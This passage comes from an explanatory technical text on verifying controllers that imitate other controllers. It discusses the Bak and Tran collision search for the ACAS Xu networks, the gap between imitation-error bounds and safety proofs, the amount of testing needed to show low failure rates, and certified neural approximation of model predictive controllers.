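If no cells are left for any of the sets, the system with rounding is safe. If a path leads back to the starting distance, the program replays it with the networks but without rounding. If the aircraft don't collide in the replay, the program makes the grid finer and tries again. Bak and Tran prove that this process eventually produces either a safety proof for the system with rounding or a real collision for the system without it.

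With a coarse grid, the search found collisions within a minute, and these collisions also occurred without rounding. In one, an intruder approaches from behind at 1,100 feet per second while the protected aircraft flies at 114. The networks command a right turn after seven seconds and keep commanding right turns until the aircraft has turned almost 90 degrees. After 61 seconds the two aircraft are 254 feet apart. Their initial positions and speeds imply that they would have passed about 4,300 feet apart if both had flown straight.

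In another case, the networks order a turn as soon as the intruder comes into range, but the protected aircraft is too slow to avoid a collision. Bak and Tran suggest that the system may need a longer range.

#### The speeds at which the system is safe

Since many collisions involved a slow protected aircraft and a fast intruder, Bak and Tran restricted the protected aircraft to speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. With a finer grid of 250 feet, 50 feet per second and 1.5 degrees, they then proved that the system has no collisions for any intruder speed up to 1,200 feet per second. The proof took 32 minutes and covered 3.7 million cases. It applies to the networks with the rounding step, so it holds in flight only if the aircraft also uses the rounding.

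The safe range can't extend much further down, because a collision occurred without rounding at 964 feet per second. The aircraft were 498.5 feet apart when they reached the same height, just inside the collision limit.

They also compared their search with random simulation under the same assumptions, running 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters for each row below. Speeds are in feet per second.

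| Encounter | Collisions per 1.5 million simulations | Fastest protected aircraft in a simulated collision | Fastest found by backward search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same height throughout | 17.07 | 452.3 | 881.6 |
| Height difference shrinking | 0.07 | 343.0 | 964.1 |

In encounters where the height difference shrinks, most batches of 1.5 million simulations contained no collisions. An engineer who estimated the safe speed range from these simulations would have set its lower limit hundreds of feet per second too low.

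#### What the collisions say about copying

Bak and Tran ran these encounters with the networks but not with the lookup table. Their "original" system, which collides, is the networks without rounding. The collisions therefore can't be attributed to copying alone, because the table might also turn the slow aircraft into the intruder's path or warn it too late.

Julian and colleagues compared the networks with the table in other encounters, simulated with noisy sensors and varied flight paths. The networks did better than the table on most measures of safety and efficiency and slightly worse on one. Julian and colleagues attribute the improvement to the networks' smooth output, which evens out artifacts of the table's grid. This average improvement is compatible with new failures in particular encounters.

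One of the collisions does point to a weakness of the networks. The intruder is slower, at 390 feet per second, and the collision takes more than two minutes to develop. Shortly before it, the advisory changes from a weak left turn to a strong right turn, just as the intruder's bearing passes from -180 to 180 degrees. These are the same direction, but they are at opposite ends of a network's input range. Bak and Tran consider this jump a strong candidate for the cause. They published the four collisions second by second, so anyone with the table could replay the encounters and see which collisions the table avoids.

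Proofs for similar copied networks exist, but under narrower conditions. Julian and Kochenderfer proved in 2019 that smaller networks for a simpler system, Horizontal CAS, avoid collisions when each aircraft flies at one fixed speed. The analysis took 227 hours of computing time. Bak and Tran proved the larger ACAS Xu networks safe at the same two speeds, with rounding, in about a minute.

More recent work tries to control the copying error itself. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) replaces the networks with a compact branching structure of yes-or-no tests. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) examines Safety Nets, which combine the networks with part of the table. The designers divide the input space into boxes along the table's grid, and a verification tool checks whether every advisory the network can give in each box is consistent with the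 table. The system can then use the network in the boxes that pass and the table elsewhere. This guards against the network departing from the table, but keeping the aircraft apart still depends on the table's own advice being safe in closed loop.

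## Why a low imitation error is not a safety proof

The toy Pong tree played perfectly in its tests but still lost from at least one starting state. This doesn't contradict the error bounds for imitation, because an imitation bound and a safety proof are claims about different things.

| | Imitation bound | Safety proof |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | J(surrogate) ≤ J(original) + uTε | no run ever reaches an unsafe state |
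| Starts and disturbances | average over a distribution | every one in an allowed set |
| Compared with | the original controller | a fixed unsafe region |
| Depends on | an error ε measured in runs | a model of the plant |

Here ε is the surrogate's error on the states it visits, and u is the recoverability. A safety proof is also limited by the accuracy of its plant model.

### What an expected cost leaves open

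An average can be small even when some runs are disastrous. Suppose a surrogate fails from one in every 10,000 allowed starting states, and each failure adds 100 to the control cost. The expected extra cost is 0.01, but the plant fails every time it starts in one of those states. The same is true of rare disturbances. If gusts push a drone left or right at random, the chance that 20 in a row push the same way is about 1 in 500,000. This case hardly affects the expected cost, but a safety proof has to cover it.

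The bound also applies to the total cost of a run, so lower costs on other steps can offset a safety violation. Suppose flying slowly costs a drone 0.1 per step and touching a wall costs 1, the most the theorem allows for one step. Over 1,000 steps, a cautious original that always flies slowly costs 100. A surrogate that flies fast and touches a wall once in every run costs 1, so by total cost it is far better than the original.

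An engineer can avoid this by choosing a cost that counts only violations, because the bound holds for every cost function between 0 and 1. If a violation costs 1 and ends the run, and nothing else costs anything, then J is the probability of a violation and u is at most 1. The bound becomes

P(surrogate violates) ≤ P(original violates) + Tε

This limits the copy's probability of failure but doesn't rule failure out, and the limit depends on the original controller's failure rate, which is usually unknown. The toy Pong network of Bastani and colleagues played 50 perfect games, but its failure rate could still be as high as 5.8 percent at 95 percent confidence, and an exact copy would have the same failure rate.

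DAgger's guarantee applies to at least one surrogate in the sequence but doesn't identify which, so the engineer has to pick one by testing, and picking the best test result favors surrogates that got lucky. Suppose 80 rounds of training, the number VIPER used on Atari Pong, produce 80 trees that each fail from 5.8 percent of starts. Each tree has a 5 percent chance of getting through 50 test runs without a failure. If each tree is tested on separate runs, the chance that at least one gets through is 98 percent. The engineer would pick that tree, but its perfect record would be almost no evidence that it is safe. Testing the chosen tree again on fresh runs removes this bias.

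### How much testing a low failure rate takes

If a controller fails in a share p of runs, the chance that n independent runs contain no failure is (1-p)^n. For n = 50, this chance drops to 5 percent at

p = 1 - 0.05^(1/50) = 0.058

With 95 percent confidence, 50 failure-free runs rule out only failure rates above 5.8 percent. For n failure-free runs, this limit is roughly 3/n, so lowering it to 1 percent takes about 300 runs and lowering it to 0.1 percent takes about 3,000.

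*How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (2024) develops bounds of this kind for robots, where every run takes time and may damage equipment. The method gives a lower limit on the probability of success, or on the distribution of rewards, from as few runs as possible. In the paper's term "worst-case bounds", the worst case is the lowest performance still compatible with the test results at the chosen confidence, so the bounds don't cover every run.

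Testing for disagreement instead of failure is harder to pass. Take a controller that acts ten times a second for an hour, which is 36,000 steps, and suppose the engineer wants at most a 0.1 percent chance that surrogate and original disagree anywhere in the run. The chance of at least one disagreement is at most the sum of the chances at the individual steps, which is Tε. (Probability theorists call this the *union bound*.) To guarantee 0.1 percent this way, the engineer needs

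ε ≤ 0.001/36,000 ≈ 2.8 × 10^-8

Confirming with 95 percent confidence that the error rate is below about 2.8 × 10^-8 takes about 1.1 × 10^8 independent states with no disagreements, by the 3/n rule. Farooq and Iqbal's tree had a measured error rate of 2.1 percent, so it would disagree with its network about 750 times in an hour of 36,000 states.

The engineer can also test whole runs. About 3,000 one-hour runs without a disagreement show directly that at most 0.1 percent of runs contain one. They contain the same 1.1 × 10^8 states, but only the runs have to be independent. On a real plant this would take about 125 days of continuous operation, though a fast simulator could do it much sooner. Since a disagreement is often harmless, it makes more sense to count failures. Then 3,000 failure-free runs show that at most 0.1 percent of runs fail, however often the surrogate disagrees with the original.

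### Why states from one run aren't independent samples

Each state of the plant depends on the previous one, so neighboring states are nearly alike. At ten steps per second, a car moves only a couple of meters between readings, and a controller that handles one reading correctly will usually handle the next. In a plant that follows y' = 0.99y plus a random push, 36,000 successive states give about as precise an estimate of the average of y as 180 independent ones. If nothing in the loop is random, a long run can be even less informative. A robot on the circular track visits no new states after its first lap, however many hours it runs.

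Treating states from the same run as independent can make the error look far smaller than it is. Suppose a surrogate disagrees with the original at every step of one run in 1,000 and never in the others, so that ε = 0.001. An engineer tests it on 1,000 runs of 1,000 steps each. There is a 37 percent chance that the test includes no bad runs, in which case the engineer sees a million states without a disagreement. Treating those states as independent, the engineer would conclude that ε is below 0.000003, when it is more than 300 times that bound.

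For this reason, Ross and colleagues use the average loss over a whole run as the basic unit in their finite-sample analysis. Even the runs aren't independent in DAgger, because each round's surrogate depends on data from earlier rounds. They therefore use the Azuma-Hoeffding inequality, which allows later samples to depend on earlier ones as long as each sampling error has mean zero given what came before.

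### Guarantees that come with a probability

Engineers routinely accept some probability of failure, since no bridge or aircraft is safe under every conceivable load. Showing with 95 percent confidence that a controller's failure rate is below 0.1 percent is a meaningful result, and for many plants it may be enough.

But the result holds only for the distribution that produced the test runs. Suppose the engineer samples starts evenly from the whole allowed range, and the surrogate fails from 1 percent of them. Those failing starts may all lie in one small region. If the plant in use starts in that region 20 percent of the time, it fails in 20 percent of runs. The failure rate can rise by up to the largest factor by which any start is more common in use than in testing. Random simulation of ACAS Xu, for example, often missed collisions that the backward search found.

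An engineer can repeat the test under new conditions, which is how *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* proposes to use its bounds. But someone must first think of each condition, and the paper argues that people are often bad at predicting which changes in the environment will harm a policy.

### Proving the surrogate safe directly

Engineers proved the toy Pong tree safe by using the Z3 solver to check the tree and the plant together. The proof doesn't use the imitation error, so it would be just as valid if the tree had come from a random search.

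Imitation contributed a controller that plays well and that a tool can analyze quickly. Bastani and colleagues measured the speed of analysis on Atari Pong. They had no model of the game, so they checked a simpler property they call *robustness*, which is how far the input can move from a given state before the controller changes its action. For a tree with 769 nodes, this took under 2.9 seconds for each of five states. For a neural network, the verification tool Reluplex took 12, 136, 641 and 649 seconds on four of those states and hadn't finished the fifth after an hour.

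Robustness doesn't depend on the plant, so a controller can be robust in every state and still lose the game. For example, a decision tree that never moves the paddle is perfectly robust. Proving that a surrogate is safe in closed loop requires a plant model as well as a simple controller.

### Limiting the error in every state

An imitation error supports a worst-case result if it stays below a limit in every state the plant can reach and the original controller tolerates errors up to that limit.

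The temperature plant, y' = 1.2y + v with the original v = -0.7y, shows how this works. Allow every start between -1 and 1, and let an outside disturbance of size at most w push the plant at each step. If the surrogate's action differs from the original's by at most η everywhere in that range, the size of the next deviation is at most

0.5|y| + η + w

If η + w is at most 0.5, a deviation of at most 1 is always followed by another of at most 1, so the deviation never exceeds 1. This proves safety for every such start and every sequence of disturbances. The proof doesn't depend on the state distribution, so covariate shift can't invalidate it.

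A tree with two leaves can be provably safe here. It outputs 0.35 when y is negative and -0.35 otherwise, which is never more than 0.35 away from the original's action. This keeps it safe from every allowed start, with any disturbance of up to 0.15 per step. In the recordings, which all have y = 0, the tree's error is 0.35, or 350 times the error of surrogate B. B is still not provably safe, because its error grows to about 0.7 at the edge of the range.

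#### What the bound costs: a chemical reactor

Hertneck, Köhler and colleagues (2018), in *Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees*, applied the idea to a nonlinear plant, a simulated chemical reactor. The reactor has two state variables, temperature and concentration, and the controller sets the flow of coolant. They trained a small neural network to imitate a *model predictive controller* (MPC), which at each step uses a plant model to plan many actions ahead, applies the first one and then plans again. Planning 180 steps ahead took the MPC 0.71 seconds on average, too slow for a reactor that needs a new action every 0.1 seconds. The network computed each action in 3 milliseconds.

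Before copying the planner, they made it tolerate errors in the applied action. It must keep its planned run away from the limits on temperature, concentration and coolant, by a margin that grows with each step it looks ahead. From the constants they report, the margin reaches about 27 percent of the allowed range at the end of the plan. They prove that from every start for which a plan exists, the reactor stays within its limits forever and settles near the target if the applied action never differs from the planner's by more than η. This worst-case guarantee also holds for a surrogate whose error is at most η in every state for which a plan exists.

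The tolerance was η = 0.0051, about a quarter of a percent of the coolant range. An older method with cruder margins would have allowed an error of at most 10^-41 on this reactor, which no training could achieve. To meet the 0.0051 tolerance, Hertneck and colleagues solved the planning problem at 1.6 million points on a grid with about 1,600 points along each of the two state variables. With four state variables and the same spacing, the grid would have more than 6 trillion points.

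They then had to show that the network met the limit everywhere, and resorted to sampling. They ran the network from 34,980 random starts and checked its error against the planner in every state along the way, until the reactor was close to the target. A run passed if the error never exceeded η, and 99.87 percent passed. *Hoeffding's inequality*, which limits how far the average of independent samples is likely to be from the true average, lowers this figure by 0.87 points at 99 percent confidence, so the guarantee is that at least 99 percent of random starts lead to a safe run. The whole procedure took about 500 hours on a quad-core PC, though they note that running the sampling and testing in parallel would shorten it considerably.

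The test also showed that the network doesn't satisfy the premise of the worst-case theorem, because the error exceeded the limit at least once in about 45 runs. Those runs may still have been safe, since staying within the limit is sufficient for safety but not necessary. But the theorem doesn't cover them, so the final claim is again probabilistic.

An exact calculation for 45 failed checks in 34,980 runs, instead of Hoeffding's general inequality, would give about 99.8 percent, so the 99 percent figure is cautious in that respect. However, the procedure adds runs until the check passes, and the stated confidence strictly applies only if the number of runs is fixed in advance. This makes the figure slightly generous, but the gap between the two percentages is probably large enough to make up for it. *Neural Networks for Fast Optimisation in Model Predictive Control* (2023) reviews several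 other methods that use Hoeffding's inequality to give neural copies of planners a probabilistic guarantee.

#### Replacing the sampling test

Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026), in *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, derive the limit from the spacing of the training data. *Imitation Learning of MPC with Neural Networks* (2025) introduced an earlier version of the approach. Suppose the network's error is at most e at every training point, the original's action changes by at most L₁ per unit of distance and the network's by at most L₂. At a distance d from the nearest training point, the error is then at most

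e + (L₁ + L₂)d

So if the training points are close enough together, the error stays below η between them too, without any test runs.

This works only if the two slopes are true upper limits. Alsmeier and colleagues suggest estimating the original's slope with methods such as finite differences, but an estimate from finitely many points can miss a steep place. The planner's action may also change abruptly where different constraints become active, so the nearby training point must lie in the same smooth region as the current state. They acknowledge that close spacing alone doesn't ensure this and that the engineer must choose the spacing by rules of thumb. Their closed-loop theorem relies on random noise to keep the plant away from the boundaries between these regions, so it holds with probability 1 but not for every possible run.

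For a decision tree, the calculation is simpler because the tree's action is constant within a leaf. If a leaf contains a labeled state, the error elsewhere in the leaf is at most the error at that state plus L₁ times the distance to it. The error limit for the two-leaf tree above was calculated this way, using an original controller that changes by 0.7 per unit and leaves that extend 0.5 to either side of their middle. A plant that tolerates less error needs smaller leaves, and the number of leaves grows quickly with the number of inputs. Cutting each of four inputs into 20 intervals gives 160,000 leaves.

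Engineers can also compute the largest error exactly. Schwan, Jones and Kuhn (2022), in *Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming*, write the original and the copy into one optimization problem and let a solver search a whole region for the state where they differ most. A yes-or-no variable records whether each ReLU neuron is active. For linear plants, if the largest difference is within the original's tolerance, the copy brings the plant close to the target, where a simple linear controller takes over. Fabiani and Goulart (2021), in *Reliably-stabilizing piecewise-affine neural network controllers*, similarly compute both the largest error and the slope exactly, and use them to derive stability. These problems get harder to solve as networks grow. *Scaling Mixed-Integer Programming for Certification of Neural Network Controllers Using Bounds Tightening*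 (2024) is about making them solvable for larger networks.

A single limit on imitation error for all states is stricter than necessary at some states and too loose at others. On the temperature plant without disturbances, an error of up to η everywhere lets the deviation settle anywhere within 2η of the target. If the permitted error shrinks in proportion to the deviation, say to 0.4|y|, the deviation falls by at least a tenth at each step and goes to 0. *ReLU Networks for Model Predictive Control* (2026) proves that state-dependent limits can bring a plant arbitrarily close to its target. When the target region is small, they also allow a smaller network to suffice. A tree with constant leaves can't meet such a limit all the way to the target on the temperature plant, because its output doesn't change with y within the leaf that contains 0.

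#### Where the tolerance comes from

All of these methods start from an original controller already proved stable under small errors. Model predictive controllers can be designed to have this property. A neural network trained by reinforcement learning usually has no such proof, so a tree that matches it to within 0.001 in every state gets no stability guarantee from it. To find how much error the network can tolerate, an engineer would have to analyze it in closed loop, which is the difficult task that copying was supposed to avoid.

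An engineer who wants a proof can instead copy a controller that already has one, or verify the copy itself. Bastani and colleagues did both for the stable cart-pole decision tree, and their proof doesn't use the tree's imitation error.
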